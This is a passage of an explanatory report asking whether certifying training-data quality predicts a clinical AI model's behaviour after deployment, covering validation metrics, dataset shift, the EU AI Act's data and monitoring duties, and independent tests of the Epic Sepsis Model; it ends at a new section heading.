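# Does certifying training data quality predict how a clinical AI model behaves after deployment?

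## What a data-quality certificate covers and how a deployed model is judged

A clinical AI model is a program that uses information about a patient, such as a scan, heart tracing or hospital record, to estimate something a clinician can act on, for example whether a tumour is malignant or an infection is about to become dangerous. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, which means fitting them to past patients' records. Because the records shape the model, regulators have begun to ask for evidence about the records. The European Union's AI Act requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

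Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags patients who may have a serious condition. An auditor has found the training data complete, carefully labelled and varied in age and sex. That finding concerns existing records, but the hospital wants to know how often the model will be wrong on next year's patients, who will come from one district and pass through the hospital's own scanners and laboratories.

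A data-quality certificate is an auditor's formal finding that a model's datasets meet stated quality criteria. A hospital using the model wants a behavioural guarantee, which is a claim, with stated confidence, that the model's errors in use will stay within stated limits under stated conditions. Because the certificate describes only the data, inferring the guarantee from it requires an argument that links data quality to the model's behaviour.

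### What an audit of the data measures

Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), a group at Germany's national metrology institute, compiled the most thorough list of what "quality" could mean here. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, they reviewed 120 publications, collected 461 terms for aspects of data quality, and sorted them into 15 dimensions in five clusters.

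| Cluster | What an assessor asks | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Do device errors, human errors, gaps or doubtful sources distort the values? | Two radiologists outline the same structure differently |
| Timeliness | Are the records and labels recent enough for the task? | Labels follow a diagnostic rule that medicine has since revised |
| Representativeness | Do the patients, sites and devices match those the model is for? | A model for all ages has no training patient under 30 |
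| Informativeness | Do the data carry useful information clearly and without duplicates? | The same record appears twice |
| Consistency | Do formats, facts and distributions agree across the dataset? | A scan report describes a kidney that the patient had already donated |

The framework covers the content of a dataset and excludes data governance, the documented practices by which people choose, collect, label and check data. Assessors must rate a dataset against its intended use, because they can't judge whether data are representative or too noisy without knowing whom the model is for. Schwabe and colleagues point out that a model trained on very clean measurements may do badly in a clinic where the measurements are noisy, because its training data contained no such errors, so cleaner data can be worse for a given purpose. The framework also lists distribution drift, the extent to which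 new data match the old. This seems to be the property the hospital cares about, but the assessor may skip it for a dataset that does not change, and the framework assesses a fixed training set.

The 2024 list included no instructions for measurement. In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) supplied 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions that can be quantified (of 26, after a reorganisation). They tried a selection on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second heart tracings from 18,885 patients. The results give a fair idea of what an auditor would have to work with. The tracings were 100% complete and the accompanying patient information 37% complete. The balance of the sexes scored 2.00 on a diversity index where 2 means an even split, and the index fell to 1.47 when the researchers drew a subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women. Patients' ages spanned 298 years because the people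 who released the data had set every age above 99 to 300 for privacy. The researchers had no figure for errors in the diagnoses, because most tracings carry one annotator's label and the available metrics need at least two.

The metrics respond to real differences between datasets, but Becker and colleagues write that no thresholds exist for calling a value good or bad, and that fixed thresholds valid for every use are unlikely to exist. They also write that work is still needed to find the point at which poor data begin to damage a model. They measured four versions of a dataset but did not measure any model's errors.

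The two papers, which share several authors, are somewhat in tension. The earlier one states that "data quality dictates the behaviour of ML products". According to the later one, performance also depends on the model's architecture, settings and training procedure, so it doesn't prove whether the data are good or bad. The later position seems right, and it is just as unsafe to infer good performance from good data.

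### Measuring a model's errors

Developers usually begin with a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the data, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the part it has not seen. Since both parts come from the same source, the test shows whether what the model learned carries over to similar patients. An external validation uses patients from a hospital, region or period that did not supply the training data.

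Models tend to perform worse in external validation, and many never undergo it. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) cites earlier reviews in which fewer than half of new clinical prediction models had been externally validated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. Their median AUROC, a score explained below on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the drop came from the outside patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk.

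*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual measures with an external validation of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The validation covered 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. At a risk threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer.

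Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Positive predictive value is closer to what a doctor at the bedside wants to know, because the doctor can see that the model has flagged a patient but does not yet know the true diagnosis, which sensitivity and specificity take as given.

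Two further measures use the risk estimates themselves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. ADNEX reached 0.91. It did less well on calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. The number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its estimates. A model can have a high AUROC despite poor calibration because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked. Dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though almost no one would then be recommended for extensive surgery.

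### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives after deployment. Below, X is the information the model receives and Y is the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates three cases according to which probability changes.

A shift in inputs is a change in P(X), the mix of patients or measurements, while a given set of findings still carries the same risk. This happens when a model trained on elderly patients is used on younger ones. A shift in prevalence is a change in P(Y), how common the condition is, while the condition still looks the same in those who have it. An outbreak of an infectious disease can cause this. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the findings, so the same patient record now implies a different risk. New diagnostic guidelines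 can cause it by changing which patients count as having a disease. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give another example, in which hospitals adopted more sensitive blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and a detectable level no longer implied the same risk.

Real changes rarely fall into just one category, but the effect of a shift in prevalence is simple enough to work out by hand. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and be used on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

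| | Hospital where 10% have the condition | Hospital where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

Nearly half the alarms are correct at the high-prevalence hospital, compared with about one in seven at the low-prevalence hospital. Both hospitals use the same model, trained on the same data, so any certificate for those data is the same too. Yet the model makes slightly fewer total mistakes at the low-prevalence hospital, 102 against 110, because it misses only 4 patients there instead of 20. A hospital that asks how often the model will be wrong therefore has to specify which kind of error it means.

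Calibration also worsens. Guan and colleagues describe a model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and used at one where 20% do. If sepsis looks the same in both places, every patient's odds of having it are 2.25 times what they would be at the first hospital, so a patient to whom the model assigns a 30% risk has a true risk of about 49%.

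The worked example understates the problem because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why they also vary. Most diseases range from mild to severe, tests err most often on patients near the line between having the disease and not having it, and hospitals differ in how many such patients they see. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a family doctor with two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 clear hospital cases with 60 orthopaedic patients and found 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The other took people from the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50%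 by the second's. Both calculations use the same prevalence, so correcting for prevalence alone would not remove the gap.

### A bound on error at a new site

Learning theory has a standard result about how much worse a model can do when it moves. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source population, which supplied the labelled training data, and a target population, where people will use the model. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that

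error at target ≤ error at source + ½ × divergence + λ

Error here is the share of classifications that are wrong. The divergence is based on how often two models of the kind under study disagree with each other. For each pair of models, the rate of disagreement on source patients can differ from the rate on target patients, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of this kind achieves.

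The proof compares the hospital's model, h, with the best joint model, h\*. At the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate at the target exceeds their rate at the source by at most half the divergence. At the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

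For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4% (all invented figures), the error at the new hospital is at most 19%. It may well be lower, because the bound is an upper limit and does not predict the actual error. The bound also does not distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm.

A data-quality certificate is evidence about the source error. Wrong labels corrupt both the training data and the held-out test, so an audit that finds the labels sound makes the 5% more believable. The certificate cannot give a value for the divergence, which depends on future patients, possibly at a hospital that has not yet bought the model. Auditors also check representativeness to keep the divergence small, and this helps when they have a good description of the intended patients. But they compare the data with the patients the developer had in mind, and the patients at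 both hospitals in the table above could fit that description.

The hospital itself is better placed to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can be done without any diagnoses, by pooling unlabelled records from both populations and training a classifier to tell which population each record came from. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ, however, requires known outcomes from the new site. If concept drift changes what patients' findings mean but not the findings themselves, the divergence is zero and only λ reflects the change, so comparing inputs will not detect it.

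### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether certified data predict a model's behaviour depends on how much one asks of the word.

It can mean that good data are a necessary condition, so that a model built on bad data will perform badly and a failed audit is reason enough to reject it. Something like this is surely true of gross defects, but it is less clear for milder ones, since Schwabe and colleagues note that adding noise sometimes improves a model and that over-representing a rare disease can help it learn. A necessary condition also only helps with models that fail it, and the hospital in the example has bought one that passed.

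A more ambitious reading is that data quality correlates with performance across many models, so that those with better data make fewer errors in use. Testing this would require quality scores and error rates in use for the same set of models. In most of the research that Schwabe and colleagues found, experimenters instead damage a training set on purpose, by distorting images or swapping labels at random, and measure how far performance falls. Of the 77 machine-learning papers in their review, they single out only five on how models perform with new or shifted data.

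In its strongest form, the claim is that a data-quality certificate guarantees a model will perform well after deployment. One model with sound data and bad results in use is enough to refute it. We can expect such models because the same dataset and training procedure can produce several that test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Even direct evidence of a model's performance can't guarantee how it will perform in a new setting. In their 2023 article, Van Calster and colleagues imagine a model that has done well in tens of external validations and conclude that it might still fail at the next hospital.

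A behavioural guarantee can be probabilistic, though, and the same article shows a form it could take. Researchers tested a model that predicts in-hospital death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients across 16 countries, and used the spread of results to calculate what to expect in a new group, with 95% confidence. The AUROC would be between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths would be between 0.23 and 1.89 times the number the model predicted. These ranges are too wide to reassure a hospital much, but they describe the model's errors, and calculating them required testing the model on 24 groups of patients.

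## The European Union's data requirements for medical AI

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk and sets the most requirements for high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that contain AI. Article 10 sets the requirements for data. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, here the hospital. An independent organisation called a notified body, which national authorities have authorised to check products, must assess a high-risk device before it goes on sale. The Act has no separate certificate for data, so the closest equivalent is the notified body's finding that the datasets satisfy Article 10.

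In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows that the core of Article 10 remains in place. The main change moves the permission to look for bias using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to a new Article 4a. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that permission now also covers deployers, so a hospital may use such data to check a model for bias on its own patients, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

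### What Article 10 requires of the datasets

Article 10 applies to training, validation and testing data. Clinical researchers may misread the term "validation data", which in the Act means records that developers use to tune a model while they build it. An external validation would count as testing, which the Act defines as an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before sale. The definition does not require patients from a new hospital, so a test on records held out from the hospitals that supplied the training data can satisfy it.

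Paragraph 2 lists eight matters that the provider's data governance must address. The examples in the table do not come from the Act.

| Practice in Article 10(2) | What an auditor can check from documents | What depends on where the hospital uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | Why the developer chose these inputs and this outcome | Whether the hospital records the same inputs at the same point in a patient's care |
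| (b) Collection and origin of the data | Which hospitals, dates and machines the records came from | Whether local patients and machines resemble them |
| (c) Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Instructions to annotators, how often they agreed, what the developer removed | Whether live records arrive in the same condition |
| (d) Assumptions about what the data measure | A statement that, say, a billing code stands for a disease | Whether local staff use the code in the same way |
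| (e) Availability, quantity and suitability | Counts of patients and of cases | Whether groups common at the hospital were numerous enough in the data |
| (f) Examination for possible bias | Comparisons between the groups the provider chose | Errors in groups the provider did not compare |
| (g) Measures against bias | What the provider changed and the effect in its own tests | Whether the correction holds for a different mix of patients |
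| (h) Gaps and how to address them | A list of known gaps with a plan for each | Gaps that appear only when new patients arrive |

Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body auditing a medical device can examine the datasets themselves where relevant, as well as the paperwork, and can call for further tests if it finds the provider's evidence unconvincing. These powers make the middle column of the table more reliable, but they do little to improve the last column, because the notified body usually has no records from the hospitals that will buy the device.

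Point (f) asks providers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If an alert prompts doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the hospital's records will show a high score followed by a good outcome. If a developer later retrains the model on those records, it may rate similar patients as low risk. An auditor can ask whether the provider has planned for this, but can't examine the feedback itself until clinicians start responding to the alerts.

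Under paragraph 3, datasets must suit the system's intended purpose: they have to be relevant to it and represent the intended patients well enough. They must also be as complete and error-free as the provider can make them. Errors and gaps are the easiest of these to check from the files. An auditor can count missing values, search for duplicates and have a second specialist label a sample. But the standard isn't absolute. PTB-XL, the collection of heart tracings on which Becker and colleagues tried their metrics, had patient information that was 37% complete. Whether that would pass presumably depends on what the model needs and what the provider could have obtained.

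Representativeness is harder to check because the data must be compared with a population. Under the Act, that population comes from the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. So the auditor compares the provider's data with the provider's own description of the patients. A description such as "adults admitted to hospital" would cover both hospitals in the earlier worked example, even though a much smaller share of alarms was correct at one than at the other.

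The same paragraph requires datasets to have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. A provider may meet these criteria with a combination of datasets, even if no single dataset meets them all. This is sensible, because few hospitals see every kind of patient. But an auditor who looks only at totals could approve a combination in which one hospital supplied most of the sick patients and another most of the healthy ones.

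Paragraph 4 of Article 10 comes closest to the hospital's concern. To the extent that the intended purpose requires, datasets must take into account the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. For example, the data for a model intended for village clinics should reflect village clinics. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting is presumed to comply with paragraph 4. The presumption covers only that paragraph, not the system's accuracy. Neither article specifies how similar the settings must be or which differences between two hospitals matter.

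Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This makes the hospital, the only party that can observe both the local patients and the local machines, partly responsible for whether new patients match those in the training data. The duty covers only input data, so it does not extend to concept drift.

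### The duties that concern behaviour

A provider with flawless datasets must still test the system, declare its accuracy, build in logs and monitor its performance after sale. Legislators included these requirements in addition to the data rules in Article 10, presumably because they did not think good data was sufficient.

Article 9 requires testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Defining the metrics beforehand stops a provider from choosing whichever one makes the model look best after seeing the results. A probabilistic threshold also accounts for chance. For example, a provider might require sensitivity above 90%, with 95% confidence. A model that catches 19 of 20 patients with the condition has a measured sensitivity of 95%, but it fails because a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would do at least that well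 in about 39% of such tests. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model described earlier, caught 414 of 434 cancers, which is also about 95%. It would pass because a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would do that well in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

This is the same kind of statement as a behavioural guarantee, but it holds only for patients like those in the test. Article 9 leaves it to the provider to propose the 90% and 95% figures and the test patients. It allows testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. It requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical limit.

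Most directly, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. An assessor cannot verify that consistency at the time of sale, because most of the lifecycle is still ahead, but can verify that the provider has stated the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, as Article 15 also requires. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, report the system's performance for specific groups of people.

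A hospital should read those instructions before anything about the training data, because they describe the model's errors. But even accurate instructions can be unhelpful. In the two-hospital example, the provider could declare the model's sensitivity and specificity accurately, and the low-prevalence hospital still could not tell from those figures alone that most of its alarms would be false. The Act does not specify which measures a provider must report, and it asks the Commission only to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

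Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace what happened and monitor performance. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, including the start and end of each use and the input data that produced a match, but it has no such list for medical systems. Providers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Even if a log stores every score and alert, someone must link it to the patients' eventual diagnoses to find out how many were wrong. A cancer that the model missed may not be diagnosed until years later.

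Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The purpose is to evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act's technical requirements, including Articles 10 and 15. This requirement implies that a system can fall out of compliance after a notified body has approved it, even if nobody has changed the training data.

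The original Act required the Commission to set out a template for the plan in a binding implementing act by February 2026. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the Commission instead has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. That gives device makers 11 months with the template before the high-risk rules apply to them. Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. Much will depend on the template's contents, because neither article requires anyone to find out the true condition of patients whom the model did not flag. Without that information for at least a sample of those patients, nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity in use.

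Incident reports will not fill the gap. The Act generally requires providers to report deaths and serious harm, but for medical devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and leaves harm to patients to the device regulations' own reporting system. Under either system, someone has to notice the harm and connect it with the device, and a diagnosis missed because of the device can look like any other missed diagnosis.

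None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy, a number of test patients or hospitals, an interval between checks, or a drop in performance that would oblige the provider to withdraw the system. This is defensible, because the same law covers recruitment software and cancer detection, and a figure that suits one would make no sense for the other. But without such figures, a hospital cannot infer a system's error rate from its compliance with the AI Act. It has to find the rate in the provider's tests and ask which patients took part.

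### Medical devices under two sets of rules

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) already covers medical devices, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers laboratory tests. For two years manufacturers asked whether the AI Act would also apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing concluded that it would, writing after negotiators reached a deal on the amendment in May 2026. A device with AI counts as high-risk if the MDR or IVDR requires a notified body to assess it, as they do for the vast majority. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk category.

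The amendment moved the date the rules take effect for these products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, European hospitals cannot expect a device to come with the assessment that the Act will require. Notified bodies that work under the device regulations must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

A new paragraph, Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit duties that duplicate device law. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt further rules specifying which parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 device makers may set aside. It may exempt them only where the device regulations give equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The range includes the data requirements in Article 10, so these could be reduced for devices. It excludes Article 72, although manufacturers may include the monitoring plan required by that article in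 the one they already keep under device law.

The industry association MedTech Europe wanted more than this. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argued for a single pathway, in which manufacturers would meet the AI requirements through the MDR and IVDR alone. It contended that these device regulations already contain rigorous safety and performance requirements, and that parallel obligations add complexity and paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology without raising the standard.

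According to MedTech Europe, Parliament supported moving the AI requirements fully into the device regulations, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. Parliament did not accept that the requirements were superfluous. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* describes a position that kept the duties on data governance, human oversight, transparency, robustness and logging, and had the notified bodies that already specialise in devices check them. On 16 June 2026, Parliament approved a compromise with the Council that replaced the amendments Parliament had adopted in March (European Parliament, 2026).

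Machinery makers did get their own pathway in the same amendment. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, legislators moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I because applying both laws together might lead to overlaps. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the medical device regulations, COM(2025) 1023. The full title of this *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) includes a change to Annex I of the AI Act. In *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) explain that the proposal would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B of that annex. They expect Articles 8 to 15 still to apply to devices. That is hard to reconcile with Article 2(2) of the Act, which applies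 only the classification rule and a few other provisions to Section B products, none of them from Articles 8 to 15. Under Article 2(2), Articles 9, 10, 12 and 15 would apply to devices only if device law incorporated them. St John Lynch and colleagues also report widespread confusion among manufacturers, some of whom have stopped preparing for the AI Act.

Parliament and the Council are still considering the proposal, which becomes law only when they agree on one text. In the Council, ministers took note of a progress report dated June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. By early December, Parliament's public health committee had approved its version, which, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely keeps the Commission's text with some additions. Redacción Médica's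 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) put Parliament's vote in December.

Whether the duties survive the move matters more to a hospital than which law contains them. One assessor who knows both the device and the data may well do better than two separate procedures. But if the general safety requirements of device law replaced the specific duties in Articles 9, 10 and 15, the hospital could lose the documented thresholds and declared accuracy that make it possible to check a provider's claims. The Commission will have to test, duty by duty, MedTech Europe's contention that the AI Act adds no protection, since Article 2(13) allows it to lift only those duties that device law already matches.

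### Standards and labels for datasets

Article 10 sets out what a provider must achieve and leaves the method to technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting one, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, so it does not apply to a draft.

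Standards of this kind are late, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU cite the delay in the amendment's recitals as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. If the standards do not arrive, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications with the same legal effect. In either case, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard or specification covers. Conformity with a dataset standard would be evidence of compliance with Article 10, but the provider would still have to show accuracy under Article 15.

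Providers can already use an international method, ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its first five parts appeared in 2024 and 2025, and they include a catalogue of quality measures, requirements for managing data quality, and a framework for processes such as labelling. An organisation could follow the series and have an outside auditor check its work. Because the series is an international standard, however, following it doesn't by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity in Article 40. An assessor who uses its measures also has to decide what values are good enough, as with Becker and colleagues' metrics.

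The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation that opens health records to researchers and companies under permit, creates a data quality and utility label. The label describes a dataset's documentation, technical quality, management, population coverage, speed of access and later modifications. Holders of datasets that received public funding must provide the label, and other holders may. Under the regulation as adopted, the Commission has until March 2027 to set the technical specifications, and the rules on reuse of health data begin to apply in March 2029. The label will therefore probably come into use after the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply.

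Such a label would help a developer choose between two collections of scans, for example by showing that one covers ten years and a whole region while the other covers a single clinic. But the data holder describes the collection before anyone has decided what model to build from it, whereas Article 10's requirements for data depend on the intended purpose. A well-labelled archive of adult chest scans could be excellent for a model that reads adult scans but useless for one meant for children.

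### What a provenance check catches

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, give good reason to think that even requirements as loose as those in Article 10 can catch some poor datasets. They examined two large datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, that anyone can download from Kaggle, a website for data analysis practice and competitions. They compared the available information with nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. Neither dataset came with any account of when, where, why or how the records were collected, and the researchers could not establish that the data were authentic.

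Gibson and colleagues nonetheless found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models from the two datasets. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models.

An auditor applying Article 10 would find that the provider could not say where the data came from or how they were collected, which paragraph 2(b) covers. The auditor also could not judge whether the records represent the intended patients, as paragraph 3 requires, without knowing whose records they are or whether they describe real patients at all. Both problems would be clear without a numerical threshold. However, the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so Article 10 would not apply to most of the 125 studies unless someone turned their models into products. Gibson and colleagues want journals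 and data repositories to require provenance information, which would catch the problem earlier.

If someone had invented the stroke records with a simple formula, a held-out test would probably have missed it. A model could learn the formula from 80% of the records and predict the remaining 20% very well. Its AUROC would be high and would accurately describe its performance on that file. External validation on real patients could reveal the problem, but asking where the records came from takes much less work and is possible before anyone trains a model.

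Gibson and colleagues assessed the data and the reporting rather than the models' errors on patients, so their study does not show how often the three models in clinical use were wrong. One of them might work tolerably if its dataset is genuine. A hospital would still be right to refuse all three, because it would have no basis for expecting them to work. Models trained on properly documented data from real patients in known hospitals pose a harder problem.

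## A sepsis alert tested at new hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that Epic Systems includes in its patient-record software. Epic developed it from real patients' records, so it does not share the basic fault of the Kaggle models. Outside researchers have since tested its two versions at more than twenty hospitals. Their results differ from Epic's figures, and the reasons for the gap can be compared with what a careful review of the data would have found.

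### How the model works

Sepsis is easier to treat early, and the alert is supposed to warn staff about patients who are about to develop it. The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item it takes from the record, such as an order for antibiotics, by a fixed weight and converts the sum of the products into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting, which reduces the influence of chance patterns in the training records. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and displays an alert once the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

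Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the encounters came from three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

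### The first independent test

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They used records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital, between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the stays divided as follows:

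| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33%, the specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients, once each, to find one with sepsis. If they had examined patients again at every alert to look for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

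Most of the septic patients the model flagged were getting treatment anyway. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Of the 1,709 septic patients the model missed, 60% received antibiotics in time and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged roughly one in five of the patients whose treatment was late, and the hospital would have had 38 stays with an alert for each late-treated patient flagged.

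Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to review many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. It said the 183 patients counted in the model's favour because staff might otherwise have missed them.

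A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it does not depend on the threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that a committee at Michigan Medicine had chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's own alerts, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

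Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An alert with poor accuracy might still help if it makes staff act sooner, although that benefit would not make the vendor's accuracy figures correct. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a possible example, a sepsis alert that performed worse in two children's emergency departments than its vendor had reported. After the alert was introduced, children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Because the study compared results before and after the introduction, it can't separate the alert's effect from that of the new staff meetings that came with it.

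### Scores from after the doctors had acted

A clinician who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, fluids, antibiotics and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. These orders enter the patient's record, and the first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a clinician already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer reaches the model through its inputs. Leakage makes a model look accurate on old records, although clinicians learn nothing new from it.

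Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from October 2018 to December 2020. The hospital switched the alert off for part of that period because of COVID-19. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a given point in the stay, and varied that point.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
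|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before a clinician's first order for suspected sepsis as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is the relevant one for an early warning. At that stage, 5% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so picking patients at random would have worked as well. The timing affected most cases, because clinicians had placed an order before the criteria were met in 85% of the stays with sepsis.

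Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the last two rows, compared with 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's. Early in a stay, the record contains less for any model to use. The scoring method may also have contributed. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, so many patients without sepsis may have had far longer to reach a high score.

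Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the values in the first two rows. So choosing different scores to count could produce a gap as large as the one the Michigan researchers found, even with the same model and patients.

### A label taken from billing codes

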